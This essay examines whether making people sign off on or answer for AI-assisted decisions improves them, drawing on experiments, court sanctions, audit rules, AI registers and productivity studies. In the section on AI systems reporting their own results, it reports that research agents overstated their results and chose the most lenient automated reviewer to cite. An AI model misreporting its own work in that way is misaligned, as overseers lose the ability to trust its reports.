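In most of these experiments a researcher was in the room. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no supervisor present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared resources differently and got different scores, but the combined score of player and partner did not differ significantly. Players' ratings of how ready they were to justify their choices did not differ significantly either.

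### Experiments with current AI

The hiring experiment in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) most closely resembles what most organisations do now. The researchers asked 93 people, nearly all students, to act as recruiters and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard, supposedly run by AI, had already rated the applicants, and the researchers had planted three mistakes per job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find the mistakes only by opening an applicant's details.

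One group read that EU data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that the decision was their responsibility, and that they would have to explain it afterwards. They felt more responsible than the control group, scoring 3.5 out of 5 against 2.6, but they did not check more. A second group did check more after reading that similar systems had made errors and that they should look at all the relevant information before deciding. People who checked more tended to choose better applicants.

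A statement of responsibility tells people that they will be in trouble if something is wrong, whereas the warning told them that something probably was wrong. The home insurer's approval form most likely contains only the first kind of sentence, but it could easily include a line such as "the last version put 30 honest claims a week in the fraud queue". *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also reports that warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases.

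Doctors responded in much the same way. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, randomly assigned 96 licensed doctors in China to four equal groups. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could then revise any diagnosis that differed from it.

- The control group received no statement about responsibility and got 59.2% of the final diagnoses right.
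- Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6%.
- Physicians who read that they shared it equally with the AI's developers got 49.6%. The drop was not quite statistically significant, but their confidence matched their accuracy significantly less well.
- A fourth group saw reminders of their responsibility only when they and the AI disagreed, and got 71.7%.

With 24 physicians per group, the true effect of full responsibility could be anywhere from about nine points worse to ten points better. The fourth group's gain was larger, about one extra case in ten, but the prompt they saw when they disagreed with the AI might have worked because it mentioned responsibility or because it made them pause. They also revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, so some of the gain may have come from accepting good advice. The prompt did not appear when the physician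 and the AI made the same mistake.

None of the statements in these two experiments carried a real penalty. Shaw and Nave used money in theirs. They gave 450 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant rigged to be wrong on some of them. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. When these participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people with neither pay nor feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Yet they got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they did without it.

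The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which one helped. The head of claims has plenty at stake, but she doesn't find out within an hour of each approval whether it was right.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested something closer to a refusal to sign. They asked people obscure questions about films, which the AI almost always got wrong, and let them decline to answer. In one of five experiments, with 843 participants, some would gain 10 cents for a right answer or lose 10 cents for a wrong one, and saw a reminder before every question.

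| | Declined to answer, no money at stake | Declined to answer, money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 32% | 41% |
| With AI available | 2% | 8% |

Money made people more willing to decline and less inclined to ask the AI, but access to the AI had a much larger effect. With money at stake, accuracy among people with AI rose from 11% to 16%, compared with 27% or 28% among people without it. Similarly, a head of claims who reads an AI summary of the validator's report might no longer realise that she knows too little to approve, and the prospect of a fine might only partly restore that awareness.

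These experiments all involved small sums. The 75 pence bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no effect, while 10 and 20 cents per answer had some, so the size of the reward clearly isn't all that matters. Laboratory experiments can't threaten anyone's career, and such a threat could have a much larger effect, or could mostly cause fear. Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, described an imaginary system for predicting sepsis to 292 medical students and physicians, who saw it as more of a threat to their professional identity when it required a signature. The experiment didn't measure care or accuracy, but people who feel threatened by a tool may avoid it even when it would help the patient.

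### When accountability improves a decision

Older research on accountability helps explain the mixed results. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know what their audience wants to hear.

Timing matters because someone who expects questions has a reason to look for flaws in her argument while she can still change her mind. If the head of claims learns in September that she is accountable for the April launch, she can only defend it. The insurer's accountability record identifies her and, because her acceptance is dated, lets an auditor see whether accountability could have affected the decision.

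Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountable people often put in more effort and decide better, but that guessing at a third party's preferences can make their decisions worse. When people know what their audience wants, the easiest course is to supply it. For example, a head of claims who answers only to a board that has announced the launch date knows that the board wants her to approve the launch. An outside auditor who might ask about anything would give her more reason to think carefully.

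The effect of accountability also depends on what people are accountable for. naviHealth's care coordinators were personally accountable, with their jobs at risk, for keeping patients' stays close to the program's estimate, and this probably made them agree with the program. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) identifies badly aligned incentives more generally as a source of over-reliance on AI.

Researchers distinguish process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they are judged only on the result. At the insurer, process accountability would mean asking the head of claims what she compared before approving the system, while outcome accountability would mean cutting her bonus if honest customers waited too long. Most psychologists have preferred process accountability, because people judged only on results tend to become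 anxious, cling to failing plans and think less flexibly, and because a careful decision can turn out badly through bad luck.

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to one of four groups. One group was judged on following good forecasting practice (process accountability), one on accuracy (outcome accountability), one on a mixture of the two, and one answered to nobody. Over ten months, the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Together, the three accountable groups forecast more accurately than the group that answered to nobody. Forecasters judged on accuracy did better than those judged on process, and their lead grew over time. Process accountability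 had a different benefit, because people who read those forecasters' explanations made better forecasts themselves.

Chang and colleagues think earlier studies missed this because most of them lasted a single session and used tasks with known best methods. Their forecasters had months to learn from results. A head of claims who approves one major system a year gets almost no such practice, so the insurer should ask how she reached that decision. She can reasonably answer for results on the fraud queue, because it produces new figures every week.

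### Executives, auditors and the top of the form

After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies to certify their financial reports, and made knowingly certifying a false one punishable by prison. The accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that companies then relied less on accounting adjustments to make their profits look better. They relied more on business decisions that executives did not have to certify as sensible, such as cutting research or discounting products before the end of the year.

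The law also created a new audit regulator and required audits of internal controls, and the large accounting firm Arthur Andersen had just collapsed. Any of these could have caused the improvement in the accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied an earlier order that made executives of the largest companies swear to their accounts by August 2002. The stock market barely reacted, whether or not a company's executives had certified. This suggests investors learned little from the signatures, though an executive might still have read the accounts more closely before signing.

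Rules that identify individual auditors provide a narrower test. Since 2008, the partner in charge of a British company audit has had to sign the report in their own name as well as the firm's. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found signs of better audits afterwards, including fewer suspicious accounting adjustments and more reports with reservations, but fees also rose. Researchers found no clear improvement from a similar Dutch rule. In the United States, firms have had to disclose the partner's name since 2017. Lauren Cunningham and colleagues compared companies affected at different times and found no consistent gain in audit quality. American partners already answered to their firms and to inspectors, so publishing their names may have added little, as with the pilots.

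A third line of evidence, on where people sign a form, has been retracted. In 2012, five researchers reported that people are more honest if they sign at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. One of their experiments used a car insurer's customers, who had supposedly reported about 10% more mileage when the signature came first. In 2020 the same researchers, with others, published a series of failed attempts to repeat the finding. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the mileage data, and the journal retracted the paper. The customers' mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with none higher, which no real group of drivers would produce. Organisations that moved their signature boxes because of this result should not expect any benefit, though the retraction does not show whether signing itself has an effect.

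### The rise in invented court cases

Court filings seem to be a large natural test of whether signing AI-assisted work makes people more careful. US lawyers who sign a federal filing already certify that they made a reasonable inquiry, and judges have fined many who did not. Yet US cases involving AI-generated errors rose from 526 in all of 2025 to 574 in the first half of 2026, more than doubling the monthly rate, according to Legal Reader, which used a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. An analysis by the company LawDistrict found that 53% of the errors were citations of cases that do not exist.

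The count could rise even if signing filings makes lawyers more careful. Many more people were using AI to draft filings in 2026. If their number tripled while the number of bad cases per month doubled, each AI-assisted filing had become about a third less likely to contain a known error. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for false citations, which raises the count even if lawyers are no more careless. The database also omits lawyers who checked every case because they feared a fine.

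About 60% of the US cases involved people without lawyers. These people also sign their filings, but they have no licence to lose and may not know that AI tools invent cases. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64 of 100 British entries to people without lawyers and 18 to lawyers and law firms. Lee warns that these shares do not show how often each group makes mistakes, which would require knowing how many filings each group made.

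The American increase remains when people without lawyers are excluded, though. If they accounted for 60% of cases in both periods, the remaining cases rose from about 210 in twelve months to about 230 in six. Growth in AI use may explain that rise too, but nobody has shown that it does.

Penalties may be too light and too unpredictable to make people more careful. LawDistrict counted just over $1.15 million in fines and similar penalties, or about $1,000 per case if spread over the 1,100 cases since the start of 2025. Legal Reader notes that similar errors have led to anything from a warning to a suspension.

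Heavier pressure on one lawyer did not make him more careful either. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes *Flycatcher*, a trademark case in New York. In June 2025 the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. Judge Katherine Failla ordered him to explain, and his explanation contained another false citation. While that matter was pending, he filed a third document citing another invented case. He told the court that he had used AI to review his brief three times, but he had never checked the citations himself.

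On 5 February 2026 the judge found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and entered judgment against his client because of his conduct. On 9 October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had exposed the citations. She had cut the fees by 10%, mainly because the sanctioned lawyer worked alone and could not afford more.

One stubborn lawyer can't show how most lawyers respond to a warning. But the case shows that an accountable person can put in extra work, here three rounds of AI review, without personally examining anything. The fee award may do more good than the threat to the lawyer, because it pays opponents to look for false citations, which makes careless signatories more likely to be caught.

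In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr, in Texas, began requiring lawyers to sign an additional certificate stating either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output against a traditional source. Other judges adopted similar orders, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered such a rule and dropped it in 2024. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether these orders reduce false citations.

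### Experiments that would settle the question

Many federal districts assign cases to judges at random, so those orders could provide a fair test. In districts where only some judges require the certificate, researchers could use software to check every citation in a large sample of filings, whether or not anybody had complained. If lawyers who must certify make fewer errors than others in the same court, the extra signature helps. Comparing the same judges' cases before and after the order would guard against the possibility that stricter judges get more careful filings anyway.

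For deployment decisions, one relevant experiment is already under way. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, plan to have about 400 people forecast product demand with an AI tool and to vary whether the participant or an outside team answers for the tool's errors. In a second experiment of the same size, they will separate three things that "accountability" usually lumps together: who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI. They measure reliance as

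weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (AI forecast − first forecast)

Someone who first forecasts 100 units, sees the AI forecast 140 and settles on 130 has moved three-quarters of the way to the AI's forecast, which gives a weight of 0.75. A lower weight isn't necessarily better, so the researchers also measure how far each forecast is from the actual figure. The study is due to run until December 2027.

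Product forecasts are still small, repeated judgements. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes varying people's accountability and measuring how many planted errors they correct and how long they spend checking. To learn about approvals, researchers would have to do this with real managers and realistic deployment files, some with a planted fault such as a forecast that exceeds a team's capacity. They could randomly assign the managers to four groups.

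| Group | What managers learn before opening the file | What a higher catch rate than the first group's would show |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Several people will approve it jointly | (comparison group) |
| Named, for results | One manager's bonus depends on how the system performs | Personal stakes in the outcome help |
| Named, for process | An outsider will question one manager about how they decided | Expecting questions helps |
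| Warned | Several people will approve it jointly, and here are the faults that earlier files contained | Information helps without a name |

Suppose managers in the first group catch 20% of the faults, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 35%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 135 faulty files

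If each manager reviews five files, the results are not independent, because a careful manager will tend to catch several. A modest correlation of 0.2 between one manager's files multiplies the number of files needed by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, which gives about 243 files, or 49 managers, per group. The four groups need nearly 200 managers in total, more than one insurer could supply, so a regulator or trade body would have to recruit them from many firms.

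The managers would also need files without faults, because someone who refused every file would catch every fault without being careful. They should repeat the exercise six months later, because an insurer needs its head of claims to be as careful with the tenth update as she was on 14 April. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

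## Can results be traced to the person who claims them?

People take credit for good results as well as responsibility for bad ones. In June, before the first complaint, the insurer's analyst wrote in his half-year review that he had found an AI use that cut claims handling time by 30%, and the validator added the project to her CV. Liability rules have little to do with either statement, because a court can decide who must compensate a customer without learning whose idea the system was or whether it saved any time.

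Other people need to know whether the system caused the saving, and whether this particular person found the use or checked that it worked, because they assume both when they make decisions. The insurer has to decide the analyst's bonus. A professional body that assesses portfolios may count the project towards a credential, and another insurer may hire the validator as a consultant because of it. An investor may pay more for the vendor's shares after hearing the 30% figure, and a regulator may treat the same figure as a reason to allow a wider use.

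### Who identified the use

The analyst's best evidence is his January proposal. If he sent its hash to the outside auditor that week, he can prove that the text existed then, but not that he had the idea first or thought of it himself.

The content of the proposal can prove more. A problem statement with figures from the insurer's own files, such as how long simple claims wait behind complicated ones, shows that somebody studied the claims process before choosing a product. The FCA has criticised firms for building tools without a defined need, so a regulator might look for this too. A chatbot can write a convincing list of rejected alternatives in a minute, even after the decision, so such a list shows that the analyst compared options only if he can point to the work behind it, such as a quote for two more handlers or a trial of fixed rules on last year's claims.

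It is much harder to establish where an idea came from. Suppose the vendor had shown the same three queues to the whole department the previous autumn, a handler had complained over lunch that simple claims took too long, and the analyst had then asked a chatbot where a home insurer could use AI. The vendor, the handler and the analyst could each fairly claim a part in the idea. If the analyst used the company's chatbot account, the log would show what the chatbot suggested, but if he used his own phone, the insurer has no log, and the lack of one can't prove that he thought of the idea alone.

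Until 2013, when two people claimed the same invention, the United States tried to work out who had invented it first, which could mean arguing over old notebooks and witnesses. It now generally favours the first inventor to file for a patent, unless that person took the idea from somebody else. An organisation could similarly credit the first person to file a proposal that states a problem, and require that person to declare where the idea came from. The analyst would then claim only that he proposed the system in January after seeing the vendor present it. If he left out the presentation, anyone who attended it could contradict him.

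How much credit he deserves also depends on what would have happened without him. If the head of claims already had a meeting with the vendor in her diary for March, he only brought the purchase forward by about two months, so a bonus based on several years of savings would overpay him.

### What public registers record

Several governments publish registers of their AI uses, which show how much an organisation will record about purpose and ownership when it has to. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires US agencies to state what problem each listed use is intended to solve, what benefits they expect, what the system produces, when it went live and whether a vendor supplied it. Agencies must also give an email address, which they may replace with a general mailbox in the public version. The form has no field for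 who proposed the use or who approved it. For deployed high-impact uses, agencies also state whether there was an independent review, but they don't have to name the reviewer.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives nearly the same total for 2025 but calls it a 69% rise, which implies more than 2,100 uses in 2024. Because counts of the same programme for 2024 can differ this much, a claim about minutes saved since last year needs a very clear starting figure.

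Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about managing risks. Most entries didn't explain how the system was developed. Contractors had worked on about 63% of the roughly 1,600 that did. The register doesn't show whether those contractors also suggested the systems. GAO, Congress's audit office, had earlier recommended that fifteen agencies complete or correct their inventories.

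Britain's register comes closer to showing who identified a use and why. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a public body describes a tool's expected benefit, the process it replaces and the alternatives considered, and identifies a senior responsible owner by job title rather than by name. In the guidance's fictional example, the Head of Education Division is the owner of an algorithm that a council uses to allocate about 3,000 secondary school places a year. The council decided against keeping its old spreadsheets because they depended on the knowledge of one employee, who might leave.

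The council expects to save four weeks' work for five full-time staff, or around 15 minutes a child. An auditor could check that later if somebody had timed the old process. The council also expects fewer errors, but nobody could check this because the example doesn't give the old error rate. Giving a job title instead of a name is less of a problem, because personnel records can identify the person if the entry has a date. The example doesn't say who suggested the algorithm.

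According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for all departments and for other public bodies that serve the public directly. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an unofficial count, found 136 records from 73 bodies. That figure can't be compared with the American total, because the British standard covers only tools that influence decisions affecting the public or deal with people directly.

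Canada published a trial version of its AI register in November 2025. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa counted 409 entries, each with a short description of the results officials expected. She suggested adding the actual results, such as how far a system had reduced a backlog, whether it saved money and whether it generated complaints. In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the government promises information on accountability and "success metrics", with a second version of the register due by the end of 2026.

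Publishing information helps only if people can find and use it. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes a study by an Australian research centre in which many agencies' compulsory statements were hard to find or contained little information.

These registers mostly contain forecasts. They could help an investigator establish why an organisation said it wanted a system, but a reader can't learn from a forecast whether the system worked.

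### Seven minutes, not twelve

The analyst's 30% is based on real figures. Handlers in his office spent an average of 40 minutes on each claim in the first quarter and 28 minutes in June, a fall of 30%.

Suppose the insurer has a second office, which didn't get the system. It also averaged 40 minutes in the first quarter, and its average fell to 35 minutes in June. Something other than the system helped both offices, perhaps a new online form that collects photographs at the start. The system accounts for the difference between the two falls:

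(40 − 28) − (40 − 35) = 12 − 5 = 7 minutes

This calculation, which economists call difference in differences, assumes that the first office would also have improved by five minutes without the system. The insurer can test that by checking whether the two offices' times moved together in earlier years. Even then, two offices are a very small sample. If the second office's fastest handler had retired in May, its average time would have fallen less, and the system would have looked more effective than it was.

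Random assignment avoids this. For four weeks, the first office could use the system for half of its 400 weekly claims, chosen by lottery, and sort the rest in the old way, which gives 800 claims in each group. If handling times have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × 30 × √(1/800 + 1/800) ≈ 2.9 minutes

A measured saving of seven minutes would then mean a true saving of roughly four to ten minutes. But both groups would share one fraud team. If the system overloaded that team, claims from the other group would wait longer too, and the comparison would understate the harm.

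Handling time also leaves out later work. The system sends the fraud team 24 more claims a week than handlers used to. Suppose each takes 90 minutes to investigate, and the system also causes six extra complaints and appeals a week, each taking an hour.

| Step | Hours saved per week |
|---|---|
| The analyst's claim: 12 minutes on each of 400 claims | 80 |
| After comparison with the second office: 7 minutes on each | 47 |
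| After 24 extra fraud investigations | 11 |
| After six extra complaints and appeals | 5 |

The system still saves time, but only about a seventeenth of what the analyst claimed. Nobody noticed in June because the fraud team had no time for the extra investigations, which were still in the queue along with the customer's claim for the burned kitchen. The table also puts no value on the time customers spend waiting.

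The insurer should choose its measure before the launch, because a different measure chosen afterwards can reverse the result. Suppose handlers used to refer 20 claims a week, ten of them fraudulent, and the system now flags 44, of which 14 are fraudulent. Someone who counts frauds flagged can report a 40% improvement. But the fraud team still clears only 20 claims a week, and on average about six of those will now be frauds, so the insurer confirms about four fewer each week. Handlers can also distort a measure without lying. If they open two files for one kitchen fire, the average time per claim falls while the work stays the same.

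Whoever measures a result shouldn't stand to gain from it. US bank regulators have long expected this of the people who test models, and the insurer's validator met the standard in March. By June the project was on her CV, so somebody else should check the June figures. That person will also need the first-quarter times, which the insurer can't measure afterwards if nobody recorded them before the launch.

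### What people believe about their own speed

Research on software developers, whose use of AI is among the best studied, suggests that handlers may not know whether a tool helps them.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

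The developers logged their own hours, so they knew roughly how long each task had taken, but they couldn't observe how long it would have taken the other way. A handler who spends 28 minutes on a claim has the same problem, and so does a manager who collects handlers' opinions.

The slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others had declined to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

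This warning also applies to comparison groups. If the insurer let its offices volunteer for the system, those that volunteered would differ from the rest in enthusiasm, and perhaps in other ways, before anyone measured how long claims took.

Even when organisations count activity instead of asking people, the result depends heavily on what they count. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool, up to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. A developer could therefore claim either a 17-fold gain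 or a 30% gain for the same work, depending on the measure.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. They couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. The study wasn't randomised, so adopters may have been about to get busier anyway, although the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. It also leaves out software that companies build for their own use.

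Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review and release what AI writes. This matters for tracing results to a person because one employee can get the gain while colleagues do the extra work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than the gains. At the insurer, handlers saved time while fraud investigators had more work to do.

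### When an AI system reports its own results

The validator may also have an AI agent run the tests and draft the report, but there is evidence that such drafts need checking. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment in which agents tried to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the agents overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI could detect this because it could compare the write-ups with the human method's result. A manager who received only the write-up would have had no such comparison.

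In another study, agents had six days and a $3,000 budget to answer research questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the work and rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents consulted several automated review tools, relied too much on the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by some of the study's researchers, adds that the agents often responded to criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings. Two papers are too few to show how common this is, but people also prefer lenient judges. In both cases, the insurer should choose the checker before anyone has seen the results, and the checker should work from the raw data.

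### Exaggerated claims and the law

Few outsiders will examine the analyst's review, but a company that makes similar claims to investors risks legal action. Fortune (2024) reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had brought two of the first cases over "AI washing", meaning false or inflated claims about AI, against two investment advisers. *The First Real Test*, a survey of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000 over AI capabilities that the SEC said they didn't have. Neither firm admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

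Kubient sold software that supposedly used AI to detect fake views of advertisements, and told investors that it prevented about 300% more fraud than rival products. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed no data and that its former chief executive had fabricated the results. He pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. The SEC also accused him of lying to the company's auditors, so asking the person who benefits from a result isn't enough to verify it. An investor would have needed the underlying data, preferably from the customers whose advertisements Kubient said it had checked.

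Prosecutors allege that Albert Saniger, who raised more than $40 million for his shopping app Nate, told investors that AI completed purchases without human help, with a success rate of 93% to 97%. According to the indictment, the true rate of automation was effectively zero, because contractors in the Philippines, and later in Romania, placed the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel expected his to be the first such case to reach trial.

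Prosecutors also allege that he prioritised investors' orders so they would go smoothly, and restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate. If so, trying the app would have reassured an investor, and a careful investor would have placed test orders through people the company did not know. Similarly, the insurer could check its vendor by choosing the test claims itself and not telling the vendor which they are.

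According to the consultancy StoneTurn, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have also acted against exaggerated claims about AI. Investors sue too. Quinn Emanuel cites seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

Enforcement works best against specific claims, such as a figure of 93%, because phrases like "AI-powered efficiency" are too vague to be false. This gives companies some reason to stay vague. However, buyers and employers don't need to prove fraud, and can give no credit for a result that nobody could check.

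### How much evidence a small use needs

A manager could fairly object that few AI uses justify a comparison group. For a tool that tidies meeting notes, a proper study might cost more than the tool. Register entries also take time. British officials say most teams need three to five hours to write one once they have the information. At four hours each, entries for the insurer's 300 approvals a year would take 1,200 hours, or most of one employee's working year.

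The evidence required should therefore depend on the stakes. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the memorandum behind the American register, calls for precautions "proportionate to the anticipated risk". Agencies can report 20 kinds of everyday use collectively, including scheduling meetings and summarising long reports, but answer nine additional questions about deployed high-impact uses. The insurer could use three levels of evidence.

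| Use | Evidence of who identified it | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying meeting notes | The proposer's name and one line on the need | None, so nobody may claim a saving |
| Drafting letters to customers | A dated proposal that says where the idea came from | Times and error rates before and after, on measures chosen before the launch |
| Sorting claims into queues | The same, plus rejected alternatives and the work behind them | A comparison group, later errors and appeals counted, and a checker who doesn't gain |

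The evidence should also be stronger when more depends on the claim. If the vendor's prospectus includes the time saved on letters, or a manager's bonus depends on it, a simple before-and-after comparison is no longer enough.

Someone other than the proposer should assign the level, because a lower level means less work for the proposer. Brookings found 32 federal AI uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but did not class as high-impact in 2025. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The government had narrowed the definition between the two classifications, so the agencies may have been right. The insurer's analyst could make the same argument about the claims queue, since a handler makes every refusal.

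A comparison group can also take little extra work, because organisations often install a system in one office at a time anyway. If the insurer draws the order by lot and starts timing claims in every office before the first installation, the offices still waiting serve as the comparison. If it has only one office and can't assign claims at random, the analyst can still report that handling time fell by 12 minutes after the system arrived, but not that the system caused the drop.
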